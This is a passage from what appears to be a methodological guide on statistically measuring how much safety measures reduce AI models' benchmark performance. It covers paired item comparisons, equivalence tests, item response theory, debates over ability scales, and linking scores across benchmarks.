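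This arrangement suits CAISI's purpose of finding out what a model could do, but the two sets of results describe different configurations. Pairing the capability score from one with the safety score from the other could make the tradeoff look better than it is in any available product. To measure how much refusal training reduces capability, researchers can switch the classifiers off for the versions with and without that training. If the safety measure is itself a classifier, the underlying model is no less capable, and any drop in its score comes from blocked requests.

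### Counting the items that changed

Both versions should answer the same items, and researchers should keep the result for each item as well as the total. Let n be the number of items, b the number that the model solved only before the safety measure, and c the number that it solved only afterwards. Then

cost = (b − c)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Each item counts as +1 if the model lost it, −1 if the model gained it and 0 otherwise. The cost is the average of these values, and the standard error follows from how much they vary. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error:

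| Items (n) | Solved only before (b) | Solved only after (c) | Cost in points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 20 | 2.0 | ±2.8 |
| 10,000 | 600 | 400 | 2.0 | ±0.6 |

The cost is the same in both rows, but only the larger test gives good evidence of it. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact version of McNemar's 1947 test. If the model is no worse, a changed item is as likely to be a gain as a loss. Thirty or more losses among 50 changes would then happen by chance about 10% of the time, and 600 or more among 1,000 less than once in a billion.

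Treating the two runs as if they used different items discards much of this information and so overstates the error. Kübler and colleagues calculate that, with scores near 50% and changes on 10% of items, the error comes out about 2.2 times too large. This would widen the margin on the 500-item test from 2.8 points to 6.2. With the paired method, they could detect losses as small as 0.3%.

Published totals are not enough for this calculation. Latif and colleagues' model solved one problem fewer out of 200. The margin of error is about one percentage point if the model lost one problem and gained none, but about 4.5 points if it lost 11 and gained ten.

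Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping items that are unlikely to change, and they were able to cut MMLU-Pro by almost half while keeping most of the items that changed. The smaller test saves money when researchers only need to know whether a model got worse. It also inflates the loss in percentage points, because the items the model no longer gets right make up a larger share of the test, so researchers who want to measure the size of the loss should keep the full benchmark.

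### Repeating the test and the training

Results on some items change between runs even when the model stays the same. Models usually generate text partly at random, so a model with an even chance of solving an item will get different results in half of all pairs of runs. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero does not remove it completely, because rounding errors vary with the hardware and with the other requests in the same batch. Kübler and colleagues cite work in which such effects changed reasoning models' accuracy by up to 9%.

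Researchers can reduce this noise by having each version answer every item several times. For each item, they calculate the difference in the share of correct answers before and after the safety measure, then average these differences across items. The standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n, where n is the number of items. With ten answers to each of 500 items, n is 500 rather than 5,000, because the benchmark still covers only 500 problems. The US standards agency NIST has used a statistical model to separate these sources of variation in the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks.

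Collecting more answers from one trained model doesn't show how the results would differ if the developers trained it again. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which depend on a starting number called a seed. Suppose a safety measure lowers the score by 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5 points in three training runs. The average drop is 2.0 points, but with only three runs the 95% margin of error is about 3.7 points, however precisely the researchers measured each model. Researchers therefore need several runs to support a claim about a safety measure in general, though a single run can be enough for a claim about one released model.

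Lu and colleagues used three random seeds for the later stages of training. The refusal rate fell 8.2 points less in the safety-text copy than in the web-text copy, with a standard deviation of 0.9 across seeds, so the difference is unlikely to be due to random variation in those stages. Smaller differences are more likely to be due to chance. Singh compared two methods of compressing a model, which reduce the precision of its stored numbers so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. Changing only the random sample of text used to tune the compression reversed which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons.

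### When a study finds no significant drop

The loss on the 500-item test above was not statistically significant. Its 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 4.8, so the safety measure may have lowered the score by nearly five points or not at all. A paper that reported "no significant drop" would be correct, but a reader could easily take it to mean there was no drop. Smaller tests are more likely to miss a real drop in this way.

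An equivalence test requires evidence that the difference is small. The researcher first states a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss as large as the margin and the other to rule out a gain as large. With the usual 5% error rate, both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. To show that a safety measure lowers the score by less than two points, the researcher needs only the test for a loss.

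Equal scores do not guarantee a pass. If a model loses 25 of 500 items and gains 25 others, the measured cost is zero, but the 90% interval is ±2.3 points, too wide for a two-point margin. Conversely, the loss in the 10,000-item test above was significant, but its 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.5 points, so it would pass with a three-point margin.

The number of items needed depends on the margin m and the share of items d on which the two versions differ. For an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, it is approximately

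n = d × (2.49/m)².

If d, the share of items that change, is 10%, a two-point margin requires about 1,550 items and a one-point margin about 6,200. Singh collected typical values of d from 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals. For a two-point margin, these values imply 749 items for GPQA and 2,164 for MMLU. MMLU needs more items because compression changed more of the answers on it, even though it is the easier benchmark. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, which is too few for a two-point margin. Safety training may change more answers than compression does, so researchers need to measure d on their own models.

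About 71% of Singh's comparisons showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within two points. The two models had exactly equal scores in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they solved different sets of items.

Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None had a margin stated in advance or item-by-item results released for the tasks in question. Five came with too little information for any numerical assessment. Ten of the other 11 had enough items for a two-point margin by Singh's approximate standard, so a lack of items was rarely the main weakness. The audit does not show that any of the claims is false, and it did not cover safety measures. But a paper that reports a "negligible" safety tax makes the same kind of claim and needs the same evidence.

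Researchers should set the margin before they see the results, since they could otherwise choose one wide enough for the safety measure to pass. Singh at first used the largest loss each source reported as its margin, then withdrew that analysis because no one had set those measured losses as standards. The margin should also suit the starting score, because a two-point drop can be a much larger loss near the top of a benchmark than in the middle.

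## Estimating ability and question difficulty with item response theory

Converting a benchmark score to log-odds ignores differences in difficulty between items. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that treat each item separately, giving the chance of solving it from the test taker's ability and the item's properties. Psychometricians, who study mental testing, developed it in the 1950s, and Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, notes that most of the best-known school achievement tests now use it. In AI research, the test takers are AI models, or versions of one model with and without a safety measure.

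### Three models of an answer

The three standard models all use the logistic function,

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

which turns log-odds back into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 50%, σ(1) is 73% and σ(2) is 88%. In the one-parameter model, also known as the Rasch model, the chance of solving an item is

P = σ(θ − b),

where θ (theta) is the AI model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Ability and difficulty are positions on the same scale. An AI model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0, an even chance on an item of difficulty 1 and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2. The log-odds of success are just θ − b, so losing 0.2 of ability costs 0.2 logits on every item, easy or hard.

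The two-parameter model adds the item's discrimination, a, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

The same loss of ability now lowers the logit of a correct answer more on some items than on others. Which of two items is harder can also depend on the AI model's ability. Suppose two items have the same difficulty parameter, but the first has discrimination a = 1 and the second has a = 2. An AI model whose ability is one unit below that difficulty solves the first item 27% of the time and the second 12%, while an AI model one unit above it solves them 73% and 88% of the time. Very low discrimination is often a sign of a faulty item, since better AI models are no more likely to match a wrong answer key. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, found that many of the low-discrimination items in their data had wrong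 labels.

The three-parameter model adds a guessing floor, c, for tests on which an AI model that knows nothing still gets some answers right:

P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

On a multiple-choice item with four options, c is about 0.25. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is then 62.5%, halfway between the floor and 100%. The table shows the effect in each model of lowering ability from b to b − 0.2.

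| Model | Chance before | Chance after | Loss in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-parameter | 50.0% | 45.0% | 0.20 |
| Two-parameter, a = 2 | 50.0% | 40.1% | 0.40 |
| Three-parameter, a = 2, c = 0.25 | 62.5% | 55.1% | 0.31 |

### Fitting the models

The data are a grid with a row for each AI model, a column for each item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for solved or failed. Suppose for now that the researcher already knows the difficulties of the items and wants the ability of one AI model. The likelihood is the probability of exactly the results it got, for a given value of θ:

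L(θ) = ∏ Pⱼ^xⱼ (1 − Pⱼ)^(1 − xⱼ),

where xⱼ is 1 if it solved item j and 0 if it failed, and ∏ means multiplying over all items. Solved items contribute their chance of success and failed items their chance of failure. The best estimate of θ is the value that makes L largest.

If an AI model solves items of difficulty −1 and 0 but fails one of difficulty 1, the likelihood of that pattern in the one-parameter model is 0.267 when its ability θ is 0, 0.326 when θ is 0.8 and 0.226 when θ is 2. The likelihood peaks at a θ of about 0.80, where the expected number of solved items equals the two actually solved. If the AI model had solved all three, the likelihood would keep rising with θ and there would be no finite estimate. Researchers therefore often add a prior, a starting assumption about which abilities are plausible, as Hofmann and colleagues do.

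Multiplying the chances in this way assumes that, once ability and the item properties are fixed, success on one item does not affect the chance of success on another. Questions about the same passage can violate this assumption. The models above also assume that performance on all the items depends on a single ability.

Nobody knows the difficulties beforehand, so software estimates them together with the abilities from the results of many AI models. Hofmann and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to 102 language models on six benchmarks. They fitted each benchmark separately because this worked better than one fit for all six. Once the item properties have been estimated, a researcher can hold them fixed and estimate the ability of an AI model that was not in the original data.

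Test results don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves θ − b, and therefore every predicted probability, unchanged. In the two-parameter model, doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations also leaves the predictions unchanged. Researchers therefore set the zero point and unit by convention, for example by giving the AI models in the sample a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

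A capability cost is a difference between two abilities, so it depends on the scale's unit but not on its origin. If one team sets the standard deviation of ability to 1 in a sample of very similar AI models and another does the same in a very mixed sample, a loss of 0.2 on the first team's scale is a smaller drop in ability than a loss of 0.2 on the second's. In the one-parameter model, fixing a at 1 makes the unit a logit, although some psychometricians also multiply θ − b by 1.7, which changes the unit, to bring the curve close to an older one based on the normal distribution. A paper that reports a loss in θ therefore needs to state how it set the unit.

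### Why transforming the average is not enough

Suppose that a safety measure lowers an AI model's ability from 1.0 to 0.8 and that the benchmark has equal numbers of items at difficulties −1, 0 and 1. In the one-parameter model, the expected results are:

| Difficulty | Before | After | Loss in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 88.1% | 85.8% | 0.20 |
| 0 | 73.1% | 69.0% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 45.0% | 0.20 |
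| Average score | 70.4% | 66.6% | 0.176 |

The loss is 0.2 logits on each item, but the log-odds of the average score fall by only 0.176. Because the logistic function is curved, the log-odds of the average probability differ from the average of the log-odds.

The 12% shortfall grows as the items' difficulties spread out. If the difficulties are −3, 0 and 3, the same loss of ability lowers the average score from 61.1% to 58.9% and its log-odds by 0.09, less than half the true loss. Two benchmarks could therefore show different capability losses from the same safety measure just because one has a wider mix of easy and hard items. Estimating each item's difficulty removes this discrepancy if the one-parameter model is right.

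### Which items carry information

An item that both versions of an AI model are almost certain to solve does little to separate them. Statisticians measure an item's contribution by its Fisher information. In the two-parameter model it is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P),

which is largest when ability equals difficulty, where it is a²/4. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information from all items. Here is how many items it takes to get a standard error of 0.1 logits when a is 1 and all the items are equally hard:

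| Chance of success | Information per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 400 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 1,111 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 2,105 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 10,101 |

Saturated benchmarks therefore measure small losses poorly. If an AI model has about a 95% chance of answering each of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two versions is about 0.9 logits, which is larger than the 0.36-logit loss when accuracy drops from 95% to 93%. If the chance were 50%, the margin would be about 0.4 logits. Both margins assume that the questions are equally difficult. For a given average score, any spread in difficulty reduces the total information and widens the margin. Guessing reduces the information further, so with a guessing floor of 25%, a question whose difficulty matches the AI model's ability carries 0.15 units of information instead of 0.25.

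The best items for measuring an AI model's ability change as it improves. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a training run on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, and found that the most informative items went from very easy at the start to very difficult at the end. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, estimates a model's ability after each answer and then picks the unused item that is most informative at that ability. On MMLU, with fifty times fewer items, it gave less erratic results during training than a random selection of items and better predicted rankings on a related benchmark.

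Using this method to measure a capability cost would give the two versions different items, so the comparison would depend on the fitted difficulties being right. It is safer to give both versions the same set of items, with difficulties near the abilities of both.

Well-placed items are no help if they measure something else. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, compare three older AI models on MATH500 and on a task that requires formal proofs:

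| AI model | MATH500 | Proof writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.0% | 94% |

The models' scores span 3.9 points on MATH500 and 59 points on the proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou rightly present this as evidence that their task separates AI models better, but higher discrimination can't be the whole explanation. In logits, the gap between GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek is similar on both tests (0.42 and 0.58), while the gap between DeepSeek and Gemini grows from almost nothing on MATH500 to 2.8 on the proofs. A single ability with a steeper curve would have stretched both gaps. The two tests probably draw on partly different abilities, and a safety measure could reduce one without affecting the other.

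### Adding a term for the safety measure

A researcher could estimate the ability of each version separately and subtract. It is simpler to put the cost into the model. In the one-parameter case,

log-odds of success = θ − b − kS,

where S is 1 for the version with the safety measure and 0 for the version without it. The coefficient k is the capability cost in logits. It is positive for a loss and negative for a gain, and standard software for logistic regression reports it with a standard error. In the two- and three-parameter models, the researcher replaces θ with θ − kS inside the curve.

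In the earlier example, ability fell from 1.0 to 0.8. With 1,000 items at each of the three difficulties, an estimate of 0.20 for k would have a standard error of about 0.06 and a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.32. Since e^(−0.2) is 0.82, this estimate would mean that the safety measure cut the odds of success on each item by about 18%, with an interval from 8% to 27%. With only 100 items at each difficulty, the interval for k would run from −0.17 to 0.57, and the researcher could not tell whether the AI model had lost or gained ability.

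These intervals treat the difficulties as known. If both versions answered the same items, the one-parameter model also allows an estimate of k without any difficulties, and without results from any other AI model. Items that both versions solve or both fail drop out of the calculation, which leaves

k = ln(items lost / items gained),

with a standard error of √(1/lost + 1/gained). In the earlier example of a 500-item test, the AI model lost 30 items and gained 20. This gives a cost of 0.41 logits, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.97. With 600 lost and 400 gained out of 10,000, the cost is the same and the interval is 0.28 to 0.53.

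If the 500-item score went from 50% to 48%, however, the log-odds of the average fell by only 0.08, a fifth of 0.41. The reason is again the spread of difficulty, which is more extreme here. Results on nine tenths of the items did not change, which suggests that most were either very easy or very hard for this AI model, and the average does not show how far the odds moved on the rest. Difficulties estimated from other AI models would usually give a figure between 0.08 and 0.41, because they capture only part of what makes an item hard for this one. All three figures are in logits and describe the same results, so researchers who report a capability loss in logits also need to state how they accounted for difficulty.

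The same approach extends to several AI models and several safety measures. Each safety measure gets its own k, and each combination of model and measure gets a further term, so that a measure can reduce capability more in one AI model than in another. If the combination terms are close to zero, the measure reduces capability by roughly the same amount in every AI model tested, and it makes sense to quote one figure. A measure may still make some kinds of item harder and leave others unchanged, which psychometricians call differential item functioning, and a single k would not show this.

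### A precedent from coding agents

A study of coding agents has already split ability in this way, with scaffolds in place of safety measures. Leaderboards for programming tasks report one score for each combination of AI model and scaffold, so a reader can't see how much of the score each contributed. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, used an explanatory item response model, which is one that breaks ability or difficulty into parts with known sources:

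log-odds of success = model + scaffold + pair − task difficulty.

The pair term is the part of ability left over after adding the separate contributions of the AI model and the scaffold. It includes any special fit between the two, differences between versions with the same name, and chance variation between runs. Bulut fitted this statistical model to public results from two benchmarks. The data included 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks that require fixing real faults in open-source software. It also included 143 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks, and most of these runs had five attempts at each task. The table shows how much of the variation in ability came from each source.

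| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, overlapping runs | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 AI models on SWE-bench Verified appeared in only one scaffold. For those models, the results can't show how much of the performance came from the model and how much from the scaffold, so the split depends mostly on the statistical assumptions. The second row uses only AI models that ran in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds that ran at least two AI models. It is more reliable but less precise, with an interval of 2% to 39% for the scaffold's share.

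Safety measures raise the same problem. If every developer applies its own measure to its own AI model, no statistical method can separate the measure's effect on capability from the quality of the model. Researchers need to test the same models with several measures and also without any, as a baseline. Terminal-Bench has something close to this baseline, because many models have been run in one standard scaffold, Terminus 2. Bulut estimated each model's contribution from its runs in other scaffolds and compared it with the ability estimated from its Terminus 2 run. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.95 across the 25 models that had both.

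Bulut also tested whether the pair term was necessary. Removing it made the fit significantly worse on both benchmarks, so the contributions of AI model and scaffold are not purely additive. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest with EPAM's agent, at 53%, but GPT-4o scored only 26% with that agent, compared with 38% or 39% with two other scaffolds. Still, the pair term was small enough for useful predictions. When Bulut held out a run whose AI model and scaffold had both appeared in other runs, the predicted score was off by an average of 7.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench. Averaging the same AI model's other runs gave errors of 7.2 and 4.9 points, so knowing the scaffold helped only a little, and only on Terminal-Bench.

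The standard deviation of the pair term was 0.54 logits on SWE-bench Verified and 0.31 on Terminal-Bench, both larger than the loss of 0.2 in the example above. A loss of that size would therefore be hard to detect by comparing one public run with a safety measure to one without it. Broken records can make such comparisons even less reliable. One SWE-bench run had a reported score of 69.6%, but its task-by-task file marked every task as failed, which would look like a catastrophic loss of ability in a study of safety measures. Including this file and a second faulty one would have increased the variance of the pair term more than fivefold.

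Bulut cautions that none of the effects is causal, because teams choose their AI models and scaffolds together. A researcher who applies the safety measure to only one of two copies of the same AI model avoids this problem and can interpret k as the effect of the measure.

### When equal accuracy gives unequal ability

One objection is that "ability" depends on the choice of statistical model. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every benchmark result rests on a theory of what capability is, and that most papers leave it unstated. Reporting the percentage of items solved assumes that all items are equally good evidence of ability. Item response theory assumes that an underlying ability produces the answers, and it can give different estimates for two AI models with the same accuracy.

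Jo and Wilson tested seven small open AI models on eight tasks, with several wordings of each question. Accuracy and estimated ability mostly ranked the AI models in the same order. But one Qwen model was equally accurate at a word-category task and at recognising sarcasm, and its estimated ability was lower for sarcasm because the questions in the word-category task were harder. (This comparison presupposes that the difficulties for both tasks are on the same scale.)

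The choice of theory mattered more for estimates of separate skills. In one analysis, poor results on a film recommendation task could be explained only by a lack of social reasoning. A second analysis added world knowledge as a skill, attributed some of the failures to it, and gave markedly higher scores for social reasoning. A claim that a safety measure damaged reasoning but not knowledge could therefore depend on which skills the analysis includes.

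The objection is weaker for a before-and-after comparison on one set of items. In the one-parameter model, with difficulties held fixed, the estimate of θ depends only on how many items the AI model solved, so it changes only when accuracy does, and in the same direction. In the two-parameter model, each solved item counts in proportion to its discrimination, so accuracy and estimated θ can move in opposite directions. For example, suppose that after a safety measure an AI model fails one item with a discrimination of 2 that it used to solve, and solves two items with a discrimination of 0.5 that it used to fail. Its accuracy rises, but its weighted total falls by 1, so its estimated ability falls too.

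Which result to believe depends on why the items differ in discrimination. If the items with low discrimination are mislabelled or ambiguous, it is reasonable to give them less weight, but if they cover an unusual topic that matters to users, the weighting hides a real gain. Jo and Wilson recommend repeating the analysis under other plausible theories and explaining any differences. For a capability cost, that means at least reporting the change in accuracy beside the change in θ.

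They also accept that benchmarks built as quick engineering tools are legitimate without a theory, but argue that people then use the scores to make claims about capability, and those claims do rest on a theory. This seems right, and it applies to the percentage-point definition of the safety tax as much as to θ.

A good fit also leaves open what θ measures. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, describes a coding benchmark taken from a tutorial website, where the AI models that trained on the site score best. An item response model might fit these results well, with θ measuring memorisation. The chapter also shows that two related abilities can produce the same correlations between items as one general ability combined with narrower ones. It suggests intervening, for instance by changing an AI model's training, and checking whether the scores respond as the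 theory predicts.

### Whether the units are equal

The second objection is that item response theory may not put abilities on an interval scale, where a loss of 0.2 is the same loss for a weak AI model as for a strong one. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) states that it does, but psychometricians have disputed this for decades.

The difficulty is easy to show. Define a new ability scale by ω = e^θ and a new difficulty scale by β = e^b. The one-parameter model becomes

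P = ω/(ω + β),

which gives exactly the same chance of success for every AI model on every item. No set of results can favour one version over the other. Yet they disagree about the size of losses:

| Fall in θ | Loss in θ | Loss in ω |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.49 |
| 3.0 to 2.8 | 0.2 | 3.64 |

The losses are equal on the first scale, but on the second the stronger AI model has lost more than seven times as much as the weaker one. Any other order-preserving transformation of θ would also work, as long as one changes the curve to match.

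Frederic Lord, one of the founders of item response theory, used this freedom in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory* (1974). He found that harder items tended to have higher discrimination in all six available sets of test data, and described a transformation of the ability scale that removes the correlation. By the formula that Ballou reproduces, a small loss at θ = 2 is about twice as large on the new scale as the same loss at θ = 0. Lord saw no firm basis for preferring either scale.

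The choice of scale can change the answer to an empirical question. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, studied how the gap in reading scores between black and white American children changes in the first years of school. They looked for order-preserving transformations of the scores that would minimize or maximize the growth of the gap. In one survey, whose scores came from item response theory, the growth from the start of kindergarten to the end of third grade ranged from 0.05 to 0.62 standard deviations, depending on the transformation. In another, the gap grew by 0.36 on the published scale, but transformations could make it shrink by 0.18 or grow by 0.52.

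Some of the extreme scales in the second survey were implausible, with scores bunched at a few levels. But Bond and Lang also used a more reasonable criterion, choosing the scale on which early vocabulary scores best predicted kindergarten reading scores. The gap shrank slightly on that scale. A claim that safety measures reduce capability more as AI models improve has the same structure as a claim that a gap grows as children get older, so it is open to the same doubt.

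Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, argues that nobody has shown psychological abilities to be quantities, and that they may have only an order. In Michell's view, a model's good fit to test data is weak evidence that abilities are quantities, because test makers discard the items that fit badly. Michell also describes a paradox about error. If testers could remove every source of chance variation, each person would solve all the items below a certain difficulty and none above it. The results would then show only the order of people's abilities, not the distances between them. In other sciences, better control of error makes measurements more precise, but here eliminating error would remove the units.

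The paradox is more likely to arise with AI models than with people. Lowering a language model's temperature makes its answers less random, which tends to push its chance of answering each item correctly towards 0 or 1. Differences in log-odds then tend to grow even though the model has learned nothing. Researchers who estimate a capability cost from repeated attempts should therefore keep the temperature the same, and not assume that a logit at one temperature equals a logit at another.

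### The case for equal units

Defenders of the Rasch model answer with the theory of conjoint measurement, which derives units from trade-offs between two factors. Suppose AI model B does as well on a hard item as AI model A does on an easy one, and AI model C does as well on the hard item as B does on the easy one. Switching from the easy item to the hard one exactly offsets the gain in ability from A to B and from B to C, so the two gains can be called equal. The scale is consistent if every other pair of items leads to the same conclusion.

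Perline, Wright and Wainer, in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, presented the Rasch model as a special case of additive conjoint measurement that allows for chance. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, used this connection to answer an earlier article by Michell. They also pointed out that researchers regularly reject item response models that fit badly. These tests of fit can only examine the assumption that ability is a quantity together with other assumptions, such as a single ability and the shape of the curve. Borsboom and Mellenbergh regard this as normal in science, where researchers can rarely test a hypothesis on its own.

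Ballou's position is the most persuasive. If the trade-offs are consistent, they contain more information than a ranking. θ is then more than ordinal even though a stretched scale fits equally well, because the stretched scale no longer represents equal trade-offs as equal differences. (On the ω scale they appear as equal ratios.) But Ballou cautions that real test data are unlikely to meet the conditions exactly, and that there is usually too little data on each person to check. Ballou also notes that another scale may have an equally good claim to equal units.

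Ballou illustrates the second reservation with an imaginary factory that rotates its workers among its machines. Output depends on the share of time the worker is working multiplied by the share of time the machine is running. A measurement theorist who sees only the output figures can build a consistent conjoint scale, which is the logarithm of the worker's share. An engineer with a stopwatch measures the share directly. A fall from 90% to 80% and a fall from 50% to 40% are equal on the engineer's scale, but on the theorist's scale the second is almost twice as large. Both scales have equal units, but they measure different things, so the firm has to decide which one it cares about.

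The first reservation may be easier to overcome for AI models than for people. A person who attempts the same question 200 times will remember it, but a language model can start afresh each time, so researchers can estimate its chance of success on a single item quite precisely and could then test the conditions directly. One of them, double cancellation, involves three AI models and three items. If A does at least as well on item 2 as B does on item 1, and B does at least as well on item 3 as C does on item 2, then A must do at least as well on item 3 as C does on item 1. Violations more frequent than chance would produce would be evidence against equal units. Michell warns that the only informative comparisons are between a stronger test taker on a harder item and a weaker one on an easier item, because the results of the others follow from the order of ability and difficulty alone.

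Bulut's results suggest that the simple version of the theory would not hold exactly for coding agents. The two-parameter model fitted SWE-bench Verified clearly better than the one-parameter model, so the items differ in discrimination and their curves cross. Ballou notes that an extended form of conjoint measurement can accommodate this. The abilities from the two models correlated at 0.995, so the choice of model hardly affects the ranking of agents. However, when abilities span a wide range, estimates that correlate this highly can still differ on the small gaps between agents of similar ability, and most capability costs are small.

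### What a loss in logits means regardless

Much of the practical value of θ does not depend on how the dispute is resolved. In the one-parameter model, a loss of 0.2 in θ reduces the odds of success on every item to 82% of what they were, whether the AI model is weak or strong. Writing the model with ω instead of θ does not change this, because both versions give the same probabilities of success. Michell quotes the psychometrician Susan Embretson making a similar argument, that intervals on the scale have a uniform meaning for the likelihood of solving items. Michell replies that a useful interpretation does not show that ability is a quantity. This is correct, but a researcher can report a change in odds without claiming that ability is a quantity.

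The results can support or refute the claim that a safety measure cut the odds of success by 18% for both AI models. Saying that both AI models lost the same amount of ability also assumes that the ability scale has equal units. A claim about odds must match the item response model used. In the two-parameter model, a loss of 0.2 in θ cuts the odds by 18% on items with a discrimination of 1 and by 33% on items with a discrimination of 2. If the item response model includes a guessing floor, these percentages apply to the odds of solving the item without guessing.

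The dispute over whether the units are equal matters least when two losses start from the same ability, because the larger loss is then the larger one on every scale. The same is true of losses from the same benchmark score. For example, a fall in θ from 1.0 to 0.6 is twice as large as a fall from 1.0 to 0.8 when measured in θ, and 1.8 times as large in ω. A developer choosing between two safety measures for one AI model can therefore rank the capability losses they cause without settling the dispute.

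Comparing an AI model at θ = 1 with another at θ = 3 requires something more. Bond and Lang suggest relating test scores to an outcome in adult life, for those willing to judge differences in scores by that outcome. They call this a solution to the scaling problem, but it measures how much a loss of ability matters for the outcome instead of how much ability was lost.

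## Linking scores from different benchmarks

Papers on safety measures rarely use the same benchmarks, which makes the capability costs they report hard to compare. Item response theory does not solve this by itself, because teams that fit their models to different results get scales with different zero points and units. Someone first has to link the scales by finding a rule that converts values on one into values on the other. Educational testers have worked on this problem for about a century.

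### What equating requires

Exam companies keep writing new versions of their tests, because people who had seen the questions would have an advantage, and one version always turns out a little harder than another. Equating, the strictest form of linking, adjusts the scores so that it no longer matters which version someone took. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, lists six requirements, which real tests meet only approximately:

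- Both tests measure the same ability.
- Test takers work under the same conditions, such as instructions, timing and scoring.
- The two tests are equally reliable, and chance has little effect on the scores of either.
- At every level of ability, test takers have no reason to prefer one test to the other.
- The conversion comes out the same whichever group of test takers supplied the data.
- Converting a score from one test to the other and back again returns the original score.

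The last requirement, symmetry, rules out the obvious method of predicting one score from the other by regression. Suppose that scores on two benchmarks have the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.8. Regression turns a five-point loss on the first benchmark into a predicted four-point loss on the second, and turns those four points back into 3.2 on the first. A researcher who converted capability costs this way would shrink all of them. A symmetric method matches the means and standard deviations instead:

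y = μ_Y + (σ_Y/σ_X)(x − μ_X),

where x is a score on test X, y is the matching score on test Y, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation on each test in the same group.

Most pairs of AI benchmarks fail several of the requirements. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice science test, while SWE-bench Verified has an agent repair software, so the two differ in the ability they test, the testing conditions and probably the reliability. The conversion between two benchmarks can also depend on which models are used to derive it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that several of Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their general capability predicted and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A conversion between SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench would therefore differ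 depending on whether it was derived from Claude or Gemini models.

A difference in difficulty alone prevents equating in the strict sense. *IRT Equating Methods* (Cook and Eignor, 2025), a teaching module first published in 1991, quotes Lord's argument that floor and ceiling effects make the relationship between scores on an easy test and a hard one nonlinear, so the two tests are unlikely to be equally reliable for both strong and weak test takers. Cook and Eignor add that no equating procedure, including those based on item response theory, works adequately for tests that differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability.

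Researchers could plausibly equate two random halves of one benchmark. The US Army did something similar in the First World War, when it randomly assigned intelligence test items to different versions and kept the versions that proved about equally hard. For other pairs of benchmarks, researchers can only link the scores. A linked capability cost expresses a loss on one benchmark on another's scale, but the AI model might have lost a different amount if it had taken the second benchmark.

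### Who takes which test

Linking two tests requires data that separate the tests' difficulty from the test takers' ability. In the simplest design, the same people take both tests, so any difference in the scores comes from the tests. But people get tired and learn from practice, and few would take the SAT, a US college admissions test, twice in a day. Testers can instead give each test to one of two randomly chosen groups, which should be equally able on average. If they can't choose the groups, they include some of the same items, called anchors, in both tests. The groups' scores on the anchors then show how much the groups differ in ability.

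AI models can take every test without tiring or learning from practice, so a researcher with two versions of a model can run both on every benchmark of interest. This is the best design available, and exam companies can seldom use it. The researcher can also check directly whether two benchmarks measure similar things by calculating the correlation between their scores.

Public benchmark results have many gaps because running benchmarks is expensive, companies withdraw old models, and giving a very hard test to a model that will score zero reveals little. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of results for more than 22,000 models and estimates that rerunning the tests would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Models in such a collection that were tested on both of two benchmarks can serve as anchors for linking the scores, just as questions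 shared by two exams do.

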